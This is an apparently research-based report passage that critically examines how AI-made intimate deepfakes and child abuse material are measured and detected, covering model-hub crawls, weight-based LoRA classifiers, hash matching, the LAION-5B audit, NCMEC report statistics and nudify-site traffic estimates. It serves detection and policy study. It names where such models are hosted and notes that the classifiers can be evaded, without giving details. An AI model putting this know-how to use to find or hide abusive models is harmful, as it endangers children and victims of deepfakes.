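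Forum users may also stop discussing a method because it works. The number of threads about writing web articles with AI peaked early and then fell steadily, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that the methods worked and people no longer needed advice. This explanation is less convincing for the lack of talk about AI-made malware, because the article writers had first told each other about their successes, and the researchers found hardly any such reports about malware.

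A criminal with a free model may still have to buy other tools and services. Since January 2026, forum members have talked more about phone farms (collections of phones that pass as many separate users) and residential proxies (which send traffic through other people's home connections). Fraudsters used both before generative AI, so a listing for either is at most a hint that someone is automating fraud.

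Outsiders might learn more from prices than from the number of listings. In 2023 one forum seller offered AI-made nude images of any woman at $1 each, or 90 for $75. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices over time to see whether safeguards work, since people will only pay for images they can't easily make themselves. A falling price would show that these images had become easier to get, though the cause could just as well be better free models or more competition between sellers as weaker safeguards.

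## What does a crawl of public model hubs find?

People who run an image generator at home may never buy anything, but they have to get the model, usually from a model hub. A crawler can collect thousands of a hub's pages, often through an API.

### What a hub reveals about a model

A typical page shows the model's name, description, tags, sample images, uploader, upload date, declared base model and number of downloads. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) used Civitai's API to collect such details for 231,252 models as of 19 January 2025. Only 9,948 of these were checkpoints, which can produce images by themselves. The rest were LoRAs and similar add-ons.

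Wagner and Cetinic also collected data on 40,630,560 images that users had posted on the site, including the models and settings used to make them. The share that Civitai rated as not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. That category seems to include everything above the site's mildest rating, so many of the images may be suggestive rather than explicit. The rating also doesn't show whether an image depicts a real person. The API leaves out images that people generated but never posted. *Civiverse* (2024), an earlier study of Civitai, gives this as a reason to expect that the true number of generated images is much higher.

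Civitai has also let users post paid requests for particular kinds of AI-generated media, a system that *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes as unique to the site. Researchers can study these requests much as they studied buyers' posts on MrDeepFakes.

A model file may contain a record of the model's training. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examined 63,288 LoRAs from one large hub. The base model was identifiable for 98% of them, but only 21% came with a detailed training record. Another 45% came from software that records little more than the base model, the length of training and a single trigger word, which users type to activate what the LoRA has learned.

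A detailed record, where one exists, can reveal things the description leaves out. Wagner and Cetinic looked for training-image captions in the 40,000 most downloaded files on Civitai. Among models with readable captions, about half had at least one sexual tag, and 5.6% had words that typically refer to sexualised depictions of minors. Automatic tagging programs wrote many of these captions and can make mistakes, so such a word is a good reason to examine a model but not proof of what the training images showed.

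### Nearly 35,000 models of real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) made the best-known count of deepfake models in *Deepfakes on Demand*. They queried Civitai's API for every model tagged "Celebrity", a tag that uploaders choose themselves, and found 34,439 models with a total of 14,908,183 downloads since the site opened in November 2022. An initial look suggested that these models were almost always meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, so the researchers counted all of them as deepfake models.

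A few people made a large share of these models. The researchers found 2,804 uploaders. About half had contributed only one model, while a single user had contributed 975.

For a closer look, they searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models whose names mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux, two popular families of image generators. They removed rarely downloaded models and plain copies of the base models, and on Civitai they kept only LoRAs. They then read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 models. They counted a model as a deepfake model if it referred to a real person, either by name or through a character the person played. About 2,080 models met this test, 1,884 on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face.

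The figure of 96% targeting women comes from this smaller set, where the researchers judged gender from the names, although the paper's abstract seems to apply it to all of the nearly 35,000 models. In the larger set, 6,883 models were tagged "female" and 99 "male", but most had neither tag. Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models, 97 depicted women. The exact percentage for the whole set is unknown, but the great majority almost certainly depicted women.

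It is much less clear how many of the models were meant to make sexual images. About 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", and well under 1% had more explicit tags. At the time, Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people but did not clearly ban models that could make them, so an uploader with a sexual purpose had good reason not to mention it. But someone may also want a model of an actress for harmless fan art. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not test what the models produced.

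Wagner and Cetinic found 33,804 add-ons that Civitai's data flagged as depicting a real person, almost the same number as the other study found at almost the same time. This agreement makes a simple counting error unlikely. But both studies relied on labels from the same hub, so both could have missed models without a label.

Wagner and Cetinic also tried to identify the people the models depicted. A program extracted names from the file names, and three language models predicted each person's full name, country, gender and profession. The researchers kept an entry only if at least two of the three predictions matched on name and country and all three matched on gender. After merging models of the same person, they had 8,243 people, most often actors. They adapted this approach from a 2024 study by Wei and colleagues, who had already found that sexual images on Civitai attracted more engagement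 than other images.

A language model can identify only people with some public record, so this procedure leaves out most private individuals. The "Celebrity" tag probably leaves them out too, though Hawkins and colleagues found one supposed celebrity with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Like the LoRAs shared on 4chan, these models are therefore weak evidence of how often people target classmates or former partners.

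### Similar totals for different things

Other studies have searched hubs for harmful models of any kind. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face that matched search terms associated with AI-generated NCII and CSAM. Some of the terms are ordinary words, and the paper cautions that a match does not confirm what a model is for.

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) studied eight hubs. They read the published rules of seven and listed everything that at least one of them prohibited or restricted. They then searched all eight hubs with 99 keywords and had GPT-5 judge from the descriptions which models offered something on the list. By the end of May 2026, they had counted 23,947 such image models.

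This definition of harm is very broad. About 38% of the models infringed intellectual property, typically by copying fictional characters. The definition also covers models for making sexual drawings of adults, although such drawings are legal in many countries. The most serious categories were much smaller, with 1,105 models labelled as sexualising minors and 935 as copying a real person's likeness.

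Two experts checked GPT-5's classification of 500 models. They agreed with 88% of the harm labels it had assigned, and it had found 94% of the harm labels they considered correct. But the sample came from models that the keyword search had already found, so the 94% doesn't measure how many harmful models the search missed.

Wang and colleagues call their total of 23,947 a lower bound because some uploaders hide what a model is for, but they also counted versions and copies separately. At least 9,760 of the entries were copies one hub had taken from another. Without these, 14,187 entries remain, and some of those are versions of the same model. The study may therefore have found far fewer than 23,947 distinct models, even if many more exist elsewhere.

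| Study | Hubs | How a model entered the count | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Civitai | The uploader tagged it "Celebrity" | 34,439 |
| Wagner and Cetinic | Civitai | Civitai's data flagged it as a real person | 33,804 add-ons |
| *Video Deepfake Abuse* | Civitai, Hugging Face | It matched a search term | Over 29,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | Eight hubs | GPT-5 judged that its description offered something at least one hub restricts | 23,947, including versions and copies |

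The newer study found 935 real-person models, compared with 34,439 celebrity models in the earlier one. Civitai's May 2025 ban on models of real people probably explains part of the difference, but the two studies also searched in very different ways, so the counts don't show that such models almost disappeared. Wagner and Cetinic cite press investigations suggesting that about 5,000 deepfake models moved to Hugging Face after the ban.

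Wang and colleagues found 997 models that Civitai had removed but that people could still reach through an archive that indexes models from many hubs. The archive stores many of its files in Hugging Face repositories. About 80% of these repositories have no description or an empty one. A crawler that searches descriptions will miss these files, so investigators would have to compare the files directly.

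Descriptions can also help investigators connect accounts. Wang and colleagues grouped models that shared links or contact details. Nearly all of the 668 models in their largest group linked to the same two documents, a price list for new models and a display of 914 completed commissions. Most of these models concerned pornography or fictional characters. A shared link is a useful lead, but it does not prove that the same people run the accounts, because anyone can copy a link.

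The descriptions were only a rough guide to what the models could do. Wang and colleagues tested 170 of the models with harmful prompts and had an AI model rate the harmfulness of the images from 1 to 5. On prompts that matched their advertised purpose, the models averaged 3.42, compared with 3.07 for the ordinary base models. The difference is fairly small, so the general models that such a crawl passes over are also a concern.

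### Why a download is not a use

The almost 15 million downloads that Hawkins and colleagues counted don't measure how many people used the models or how many pictures they made. Downloads can outnumber users because one person may download the same model several times, for instance after buying a new computer, and another may collect hundreds of models without trying most of them. Programs can also download files automatically. But someone who downloads a model once can make thousands of pictures with it and pass copies to friends, and the hub will still count one download.

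A model's download count on a hub can misrepresent how much people use it. Suppose 400 people download a model and make five pictures each, for a total of 2,000. Only ten people download another model, but one of them runs a website where customers make 50,000 pictures with it. People have made 25 times as many pictures with the second model, although it has one-fortieth of the downloads.

Hubs also count downloads over different periods. Civitai shows all downloads since a model appeared, while Hugging Face shows only those from the past month. The 1,884 deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues identified on Civitai had an average of about 790 downloads in total, while the 197 on Hugging Face had an average of about 400 in one month. If that rate continued, the Hugging Face models would pass the Civitai average in about two months, so comparing the published totals directly can understate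 Hugging Face's importance.

Some download figures are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that their most popular model had more than 19 million downloads. Their averages imply only about 17.4 million downloads for all the models on the seven ordinary hubs combined, so the 19 million figure must come from the archive. The archive mostly links to files stored elsewhere, so it is unclear what it counts as a download. It may be repeating or adding up the original hubs' counts. Because the archive accounts for more than nine-tenths of all downloads in the study, the study's average of 8,801 downloads per model means very little.

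Some people use a model without downloading it. Wang and colleagues found two companies that offered 3,930 of the listed models through APIs, and neither publishes how often customers use them. The researchers also found 1,102 software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that included at least one of the models. Only 15 projects were explicitly meant for harmful purposes. One was a sexual chat program that combined an image model with a text model without the usual safeguards, and its characters included a 17-year-old girl.

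Download counts are more useful for comparing similar models on the same hub than for measuring how much they are used. On Civitai, the hand-labelled deepfake models of women had 1,455,532 downloads and those of men had 24,364. Both totals probably overstate use because some people download a file more than once or never use it, so the ratio of about 60 to 1 is more trustworthy than either total.

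### Screening a model without making an image

Investigators cannot run a model to find out whether it makes CSAM, because even trying to generate such images is illegal in the United States and several other jurisdictions. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) developed Gaussian probing, which instead examines what happens inside the model.

Most current image generators start with random noise and turn it into a picture over many steps. At each step, the model's inner layers produce activations, long lists of numbers that later layers use. The researchers add the suspected LoRA to its base model, feed in random noise without a prompt and record the activations at selected layers. They then average these over all the steps and noise samples:

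signature = sum of activations ÷ (number of noise samples × number of steps)

The procedure never turns the numbers into a visible picture. Researchers calculate signatures for LoRAs whose training material they know, then train a classifier to tell the different kinds apart. The procedure's legal status is still in doubt. Mai and colleagues note that official guidance in Britain and the United States treats data that someone can convert into an image as equivalent to the image. A court might take the same view of the half-finished data inside the model.

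Suriyakumar and colleagues first tested Gaussian probing on LoRAs they had trained themselves, 1,000 on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography. Simpler classifiers using the raw weights sometimes scored higher, but they had partly learned to recognise particular collections of training images. Gaussian probing relied more on the difference between ordinary and sexual content, at least for two of the three base models.

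They then tested the classifier on real LoRAs made for CSAM, which they accessed through authorised organisations, and on about 1,000 ordinary and adult LoRAs from Civitai for comparison. The last column of the table shows the highest miss rate at which the classifier would still have a 5% chance of finding every CSAM LoRA in a sample of this size.

| Base model | CSAM LoRAs tested | Correctly identified | Ordinary LoRAs wrongly flagged | Miss rate that the test cannot rule out |
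|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 100% | Under 1% | 15% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 100% | Under 1% | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 100% | 4.2% | 4% |

The classifier also flagged roughly 2% to 4% of the adult LoRAs as CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that some of these may have been trained on abuse images, so the true error rate is unknown. The CSAM LoRAs also came from different sources than the others, so the classifier may have learned some difference between the sources. The researchers present the results as evidence that the groups are separable in these data and do not claim near-perfect detection in practice.

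Even a low false positive rate would create a lot of work on a large hub. Suppose a hub has 100,000 LoRAs, of which 100 are made for CSAM, and a classifier finds all 100. If it also flags 1% of the others, reviewers get 999 false alarms, and only about one in eleven flagged LoRAs is made for CSAM. If it flags 4%, the share falls to about one in 41. Reviewers can't generate images to check a flagged LoRA, so they have to rely on other evidence, such as its training record or the uploader's other models.

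Africa and colleagues go further and do not run the model at all. A LoRA changes a layer of the base model by adding a matrix, ΔW, to its weights. In the simplest case,

ΔW = γwaᵀ

where a is the cue that activates the LoRA, w is the direction in which it pushes the layer's output and γ is the strength of the push. Standard linear algebra can recover w from ΔW. Real LoRAs are more complicated, so the researchers take only the strongest output direction, called u₁, from each of several layers and give these to a classifier. They reason that a LoRA trained on a certain subject has to push the model towards that subject, and that the direction should stay the same even if the strength changes.

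They tested this on 957 LoRAs trained on legal images of seven kinds, such as birds, textures and faces. The 300 face LoRAs used synthetic pictures of children, youths or adults as a substitute for illegal material. They measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of the right category above a random example of another, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.993 for age and 0.976 across all seven kinds. Gaussian probing scored 0.967 for age and 0.986 across the seven kinds, where combining the two methods did better than either alone.

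The age classifier also made no confident judgement about any of 627 LoRAs on unrelated subjects, which suggests that it would rarely flag irrelevant models for review. When the researchers trained LoRAs to show a certain age only after a secret trigger word, the classifier still scored 0.96 for children. However, they found two moderately effective ways to evade it, and withheld the details.

The main weakness is that nobody has tested this classifier on a LoRA made for CSAM. Telling children from adults is a different task, since a parent could train an innocent LoRA on family photographs. A CSAM LoRA teaches the model about both children and sexual acts, and the strongest direction may mostly reflect the sexual acts. The researchers also tried LoRAs trained on mixtures of adult and child faces. The classifier put the probability of a child above 50% only when children made up more than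 about 55% of the pictures, so it might give a low score to a LoRA trained mainly on adult pornography and a smaller number of abuse images.

The evidence for Gaussian probing is stronger, despite the small samples, because Suriyakumar and colleagues tested it on real examples of what it is meant to detect. Reading the weights has the advantage of needing very little computing power, and it can work on a file from a private chat or a seized computer that comes with no description. Both methods examine one LoRA at a time, so they can miss a harmful capability that appears only when someone combines several files.

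## When can hash matching find AI-made material?

Platforms and hotlines can find copies of an AI-made picture without access to the model that made it, by comparing the pictures' short codes, or hashes. They can also share these hashes with each other without passing on the pictures.

### Exact and approximate codes

A cryptographic hash is a code calculated from the exact contents of a file. Identical files always get the same hash, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one. For example, MD5, an older method that hotlines still use, gives "hello" a hash beginning 5d41402a and "hallo" one beginning 598d4c20, although the two words differ by only one bit. Accidental matches are therefore extremely rare, but cryptographic hashing misses any copy that someone has resized or a website has recompressed.

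A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is one method, and Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) introduced another, PDQ, which anyone can use. PDQ reduces a picture to 256 numbers that describe its broad pattern of light and dark. Numbers above the median become 1 and the rest become 0, giving a 256-bit code. Resizing a picture hardly changes this pattern, so most of the bits stay the same. PDQ also gives each picture a quality score, because a nearly blank picture has too few features for a reliable code.

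### Choosing a threshold

A program compares two codes by counting the positions at which they differ. The eight-bit codes 10110010 and 10010011 differ in the third and eighth positions, so the distance between them is 2. The procedure is the same for 256 bits. PDQ's instructions, as quoted on the programming site pkg.go.dev, recommend treating two pictures as a match if their codes differ in 31 bits or fewer, about 12% of the total.

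The following distances are invented, but they show what happens when a platform chooses a stricter or looser threshold.

| Picture compared with the one on the list | Differing bits | Threshold 15 | Threshold 31 | Threshold 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same picture, resized | 8 | Match | Match | Match |
| Same picture with a caption | 24 | Missed | Match | Match |
| Same picture, heavily altered | 44 | Missed | Missed | Match |
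| Different picture with a similar layout | 48 | No match | No match | False match |

The number of false matches also depends on how many pictures are on the list. If every bit were a coin toss, two unrelated pictures would differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8. The chance of a distance of 31 or less would then be less than one in 10³⁶, which a platform could ignore. With a threshold of 90, the chance would be about one in 850,000, so a platform comparing a harmless picture with 12 million codes should expect about 14 false matches for that picture.

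Real pictures are less varied than coin tosses. School portraits, for example, usually have a face in the middle and a plain background, so portraits of two different children can have fairly similar codes. The calculation therefore underestimates how often false matches occur.

### From a new picture to an entry on a list

Hash matching cannot detect a newly generated picture at any threshold until someone has found the picture, assessed it and added its hash to a list. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) keeps the main list. NCMEC is a nonprofit that also runs the CyberTipline, the national reporting system for child sexual exploitation. Its analysts review each picture or video at least three times before adding it, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

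IWF often asks police forces or reporting services to confirm the ages of older teenagers in pictures, because analysts can't always tell a 17-year-old from an adult. A wholly synthetic picture shows no real person whose age could be confirmed, so the analysts have to rely on appearance.

Hash matching works best when people keep sharing the same pictures. Of the 29.4 million images companies sent to the CyberTipline in 2025, only 48% were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared in reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. But someone with an image model can make a hundred new pictures in an evening, and analysts have to find and assess each one separately. IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

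Hash matching is better at finding AI-made pictures that circulate widely. A fake nude shared in one school's group chats for a week may do great harm and disappear before anyone has hashed it.

Even a listed picture can be found only where someone checks the list. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had volunteered, while more than 2,000 companies had registered to send it reports. The 78 may still cover much of the internet's traffic, because a few very large companies dominate reporting. Mai and colleagues explain that, for intimate images, the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove a picture within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. Exact hashes are enough for this, but platforms need perceptual hashes to find altered copies.

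A match also doesn't show that a picture is AI-made, unless whoever added the picture to the hash list recorded that. Companies rarely label AI-made material in their reports. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the reporting companies labelled just over 11,000.

The operator of a hosted service can also match a known abuse picture when a user uploads it and asks for an altered version, before any new picture exists. This check isn't possible when people run a model on their own computers, because no operator sees the pictures they give it.

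### When the victim's device makes the hash

StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL, lets adults add hashes of pictures of themselves to a list without showing the pictures to anyone. The user selects a picture on their phone or computer, which calculates the hash and sends only that to StopNCII. StopNCII passes the hash to participating platforms, which can then look for matches among the pictures people upload.

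NCMEC runs a similar service, Take It Down, for pictures of people under 18. It is separate from the Act of the same name. In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 submissions concerning over 273,000 images and videos. It accepts both real and AI-generated pictures, so these figures are not counts of AI fakes.

These services let a victim act before a picture spreads, without the long wait for an analyst to find it. But nobody at StopNCII has seen the picture, so a platform can't assume that a match breaks its rules. For instance, someone could submit the hash of an embarrassing but legal photograph of a politician. Platforms therefore have good reason to look at the matching picture before they remove it.

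Hash matching is hard to use against AI fakes mainly because the victim needs a copy of the image. A woman who has only heard from a friend that fake nudes of her exist has nothing to hash. Even if she gets a copy, the person who made it can produce another fake from the same photograph, and the first image's hash may not match the second.

### The LAION-5B audit

Investigators can also use hashes to check a model's training data. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) examined LAION-5B, a public collection of about 5.8 billion links to captioned images. Developers had used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. The collection didn't include the images themselves, so anyone training a model on it had to download them from their original websites.

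According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Thiel first selected links that LAION's own classifier had marked as probably unsafe for work. He sent them to PhotoDNA, which compared the pictures with known abuse images. He also used cryptographic hashes and searched for pictures that resembled those he had already found. That search could find abuse images that weren't on any list. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a hotline, confirmed matches where it could, and the researchers viewed none of the abuse images themselves, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

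The audit covered more than 32 million entries and validated 1,008 abuse images. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the researchers called this "a significant undercount". This seems right, because they examined less than 1% of the collection and couldn't retrieve pictures that had since gone offline.

LAION, the nonprofit behind the collection, withdrew it and checked it again. It had stored cryptographic hashes of the original pictures in early 2023, so it didn't need to open any links. It compared those hashes with 16.2 million from IWF and C3P and another 3,114 from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links (LAION, 2024).

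| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matching links |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All, without duplicates | | 2,236 |

IWF and C3P together can account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links. At least 1,089, nearly half, matched only Thiel's hashes, although his list was thousands of times shorter. He had taken many of his hashes from pictures he found in LAION-5B, partly by perceptual matching with PhotoDNA, which could recognise a known abuse picture even if a website had resized it, unlike the hotlines' exact hashes. Some of the other pictures were probably abuse material that no hotline had listed before.

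LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to abuse material known to its partner organisations, and notes that many of the links are probably dead. The bound is reasonable for exact copies of listed pictures, but it doesn't hold for altered copies or for abuse that nobody had yet listed. The results from Thiel's short list suggest there could be many of these.

The audit found real abuse images in training data, not AI-made ones. It also couldn't show how much these few images contributed to what Stable Diffusion can produce. Still, checking the data is more reliable than testing a finished model to see whether it was trained on a particular picture. Mai and colleagues report that existing methods for such tests don't consistently reach the low error rates that law enforcement would need, though they work better on small add-ons. Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had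 published it. With a private dataset, outsiders depend on what the owner reports.

### Classifiers for pictures on no list

A classifier can examine a picture that nobody has seen before. It gives the picture a score, and the operator again has to choose a threshold for acting on it.

LAION used its classifier in this way when it prepared the new version of its collection. The classifier scores each picture from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be unsafe. LAION removed about 65 million links to pictures that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious keywords in the accompanying text, or roughly 29,000 for every link that had matched a hash. For a stricter version, LAION lowered the threshold to 0.45 to exclude most sexual content, which removed about 176 million links.

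Nobody checked the removed pictures, so these figures are not error rates. Most of the pictures were probably legal pornography or harmless, but some may have been abuse images missing from the hash lists. Losing 1% of a training collection matters little, but no hotline could review 65 million pictures.

LAION says it chose 0.95 because no confirmed match scored lower, but its own account mentions 92 samples from Thiel that scored below 0.95. Thiel had also started with pictures the classifier had rated unsafe, so most of his matches were likely to have high scores. The hotlines' hashes are a fairer test because LAION compared them with the whole collection, but they can't be used to test how the classifier scores abuse that isn't on a list.

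Classifiers are even less useful for NCII, because a fake nude of a woman who never agreed to it can look exactly like a consensual nude photograph. A classifier may detect nudity and perhaps signs of AI generation, but it can't detect whether the person consented. At best it flags images for people to check, and the ones they confirm can then be added to a hash list.

### A surge made mostly of false alarms

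US companies must report suspected CSAM to the CyberTipline when they become aware of it on their services. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Newspapers took the early figures for 2025 as evidence that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet.

Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford doubted this interpretation. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn wrote that the reporting form had a single checkbox for generative AI, which companies ticked for very different reasons. Some had found an AI-made picture, while others had found a user asking for one. Amazon, which sent 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, ticked it because it had found the pictures while checking training data for its own AI models. Amazon said none of the pictures were AI-generated.

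Amazon's *CSAM transparency report 2025* says that the company scanned billions of items and reported 1,098,047 over the year. Human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376 of them as CSAM, or about one in 251. Amazon (2026) repeated these figures in a letter to the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee and said it had retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. The figures contradict Pfefferkorn's understanding, when she wrote her letter in January 2026, that all of Amazon's reports concerned known abuse images.

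Amazon's false alarm rate was nevertheless low. If "billions" means at least two billion items, the scan wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless item in 1,800. But abuse images were so rare in the data that false alarms far outnumbered correct matches.

A company spokesperson said that Amazon had deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold. This was sensible for cleaning training data, because a developer loses little by throwing away a million harmless pictures out of billions, but it was a bad choice for automatic reporting. The reports didn't include the picture or its hash, so NCMEC could do nothing with them. Amazon's photo storage service, where people check the matches, reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in the same year.

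NCMEC has since published a breakdown of the 2025 reports. The figures are rounded down, so they add up to slightly less than 1.5 million.

| Subject of the report | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
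| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chats | 3,000 |
| Role of AI unclear | 133,000 |

Without Amazon's training data, about 400,000 reports remain. The 2024 number is harder to correct because it isn't clear how many items from Amazon's AI work NCMEC counted among that year's 67,000 AI-related reports. Amazon's *CSAM transparency report 2024* lists 30,744 such items. If NCMEC counted none of them, reports from other sources rose about sixfold. If it counted all of them, the rise was about elevenfold. Either increase is large, but much smaller than the 22-fold increase in the published totals.

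Pfefferkorn concluded that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume". That looks too reassuring given the later breakdown, in which about 182,000 reports concerned people who possessed, made or tried to make such material. This number includes failed attempts, and one person can cause many reports, so it doesn't show that offenders made 182,000 new pictures. Part of the increase may come from companies looking more carefully or reporting more often.

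These numbers provide very little information about local use, because companies sent more than 99% of all CyberTipline reports in 2025 and can report only what happens on their own services.

### Matching model files

Hashes can also identify model files. If a model hub removes a LoRA made for abuse and keeps the file's cryptographic hash, it can block the same file when someone uploads it again under another name. Investigators can also use hashes to check whether a file on a seized computer is identical to one they already know.

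A cryptographic hash match fails if the model file changes at all. Someone may train the model a little further, combine it with another or save it in a different format. The new file can produce much the same pictures, but its hash is completely different.

Mai and colleagues note that platforms have no equivalent of perceptual hashes for finding altered copies of these models. Similarity is harder to define for models than for pictures, because a small change to a model's weights can noticeably change its output, while two pictures with the same broad pattern of light and dark usually look alike. Researchers are trying to develop fingerprints, based on a model's outputs or internal activity, that would survive such changes. Earlier versions proved unreliable and easy to circumvent, and nobody has tested the newer ones on a large scale. For now, a hub that wants to recognise an altered or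 unknown model has to screen its weights or activations instead.

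## What do web-traffic estimates measure?

Many people who can't run an image model themselves use nudify services, and outsiders can estimate how many people visit these services' websites. Similarweb and other companies sell traffic estimates for sites they don't run, and researchers have used Similarweb's figures to measure the nudify business.

### From a sample of devices to a monthly total

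A visit is one session on a site, however many pages the person opens. A unique visitor is a device or browser used to open the site at least once during a set period, usually a month. If one man opens a nudify site four times in March on his phone and once on his laptop, the site has five visits and typically two unique visitors. A referral is a visit that starts with a link on another website.

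Similarweb estimates web traffic using data from internet providers, public sources and panels, which are samples of devices that report which sites their owners open. The panels cover hundreds of millions of devices. More than 100,000 websites and apps also share their own visitor statistics with the company, according to Similarweb's *Expanding Our Direct Measurement*. Similarweb uses these statistics to refine its estimates for every other site.

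In a much simplified version, suppose a panel includes one in every 100 devices. If 200 of its devices open a site in a month, the estimate is 20,000 visitors. Chance affects small sites far more than large ones:

| Real visitors in a month | Visitors expected in the panel | Estimate in about 95% of months |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 980,000 to 1,020,000 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 17,000 to 23,000 |
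| 400 | 4 | 100 to 800 |

In roughly one month in 50, nobody in the panel would open the smallest site, and it would seem to have no visitors.

A larger panel reduces this kind of error but doesn't help if its members are unrepresentative. For instance, people may prefer to open nudify sites on devices that don't report their browsing. If visits to these sites were half as likely to be recorded as other visits, the estimates would be half the true number for large and small sites alike. Operators of nudify sites also have little reason to share their statistics with Similarweb, so the company probably has to correct its estimates using data from other kinds of sites.

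### How far off the estimates can be

Similarweb expects its estimates to follow the same trend as a site's own measurements, but not to match them exactly, and it warns that results are more limited for small sites. Its figures for visits and visitors tend to be lower than those from Google Analytics, which site owners install to count their own visitors.

For a small site, even the estimated trend can be wrong. Alby, a blogger, compared Similarweb's figures for one of his own sites with Google Analytics over the same period. Similarweb's estimates jumped between almost nothing and 6,000 users, and he couldn't recognise the site's real traffic pattern in them. One site is too few to calculate an error rate, but many nudify sites are also small.

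*The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* (Puglielli and Craanen, 2025) lists a site with 375 visits in May 2025. That number is an estimate, and the real one could easily be twice as high. Similarweb's *Why does data have decimal places?* explains that algorithms generate the figures, which the company then rounds to whole numbers for display.

Nudify operators also use many web addresses, which makes their visitors harder to count. If one address redirects people to another, Similarweb counts a visit to both, so researchers who have both on their list may count the same customer twice. Similarweb also doesn't transfer a site's history to a new address, so a service that moves after a takedown seems to lose its visitors while an apparently new service gains them.

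### Totals that do not form a trend

*A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023), a report by the network analysis company Graphika, gave the first widely quoted total. It identified 34 providers with over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Lakatos and Mantzarlis later reviewed 85 sites by hand for Indicator, a publication about digital deception, and estimated their traffic at 18.5 million visitors a month.

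The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization that studies extremism and online abuse, has since compiled a much longer list. ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) covers 181 sites, which together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month.

| Study | Period | Sites | Monthly total | Average per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakatos | September 2023 | 34 | 24 million unique visitors | 0.71 million |
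| Puglielli and Craanen | May 2025 | 31 | 20.7 million visits | 0.67 million |
| Lakatos and Mantzarlis | First half of 2025 | 85 | 18.5 million visitors | 0.22 million |
| ISD | December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | 40.1 million unique visitors | 0.22 million |

Each study used a different list of sites, so we can't conclude from their figures that the business grew or shrank, or that individual sites lost visitors. From one study to the next, total visitors fell by 23% and then more than doubled, while average visitors per site fell by two-thirds and then stayed level. Once a list includes the most popular sites, researchers mostly add smaller ones, which raise the total and lower the average. ISD also had no traffic data for 21 sites, and its average is 0.25 million when those sites are excluded.

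The two 2025 studies show how much a traffic total depends on which sites are included and what is counted. Puglielli and Craanen reported a higher total for 31 sites than the Indicator study did for 85 at about the same time. Puglielli and Craanen counted visits, so one person could add several to their total.

Researchers also disagree about which sites belong on a list. ISD included face-swap sites, video generators and general image editors if its analysts found that people could use them to make sexual images from photographs. ISD's ten most popular sites had 161 million visits from December 2025 to February 2026, or about 54 million a month. Indicator (2025) reported just over 10 million visits in October 2025 for ten of the top sites it tracked. Visits are unlikely to have grown fivefold within a few months, so most of the difference probably comes from which sites each list included.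 Some of the visits ISD counted may have had nothing to do with nude images.

ISD cites the 2023 total and concludes that the market appears to have grown in scale and sophistication. This may be true, but researchers would need visitor counts for the same sites in both years to show that existing services had gained visitors, and a search for new services in both years to show that the whole market had grown. Similarweb has also changed its data collection and modelling over time, so even two figures for one site may not be fully comparable.

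Indicator compared the same ten sites over six months and found that their combined visits had risen by 4%. This is better evidence about those sites, though such a small change could be an estimation error. A steady total can also hide large shifts between services. One prominent service had 1.98 million visits to its main address in October, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025.

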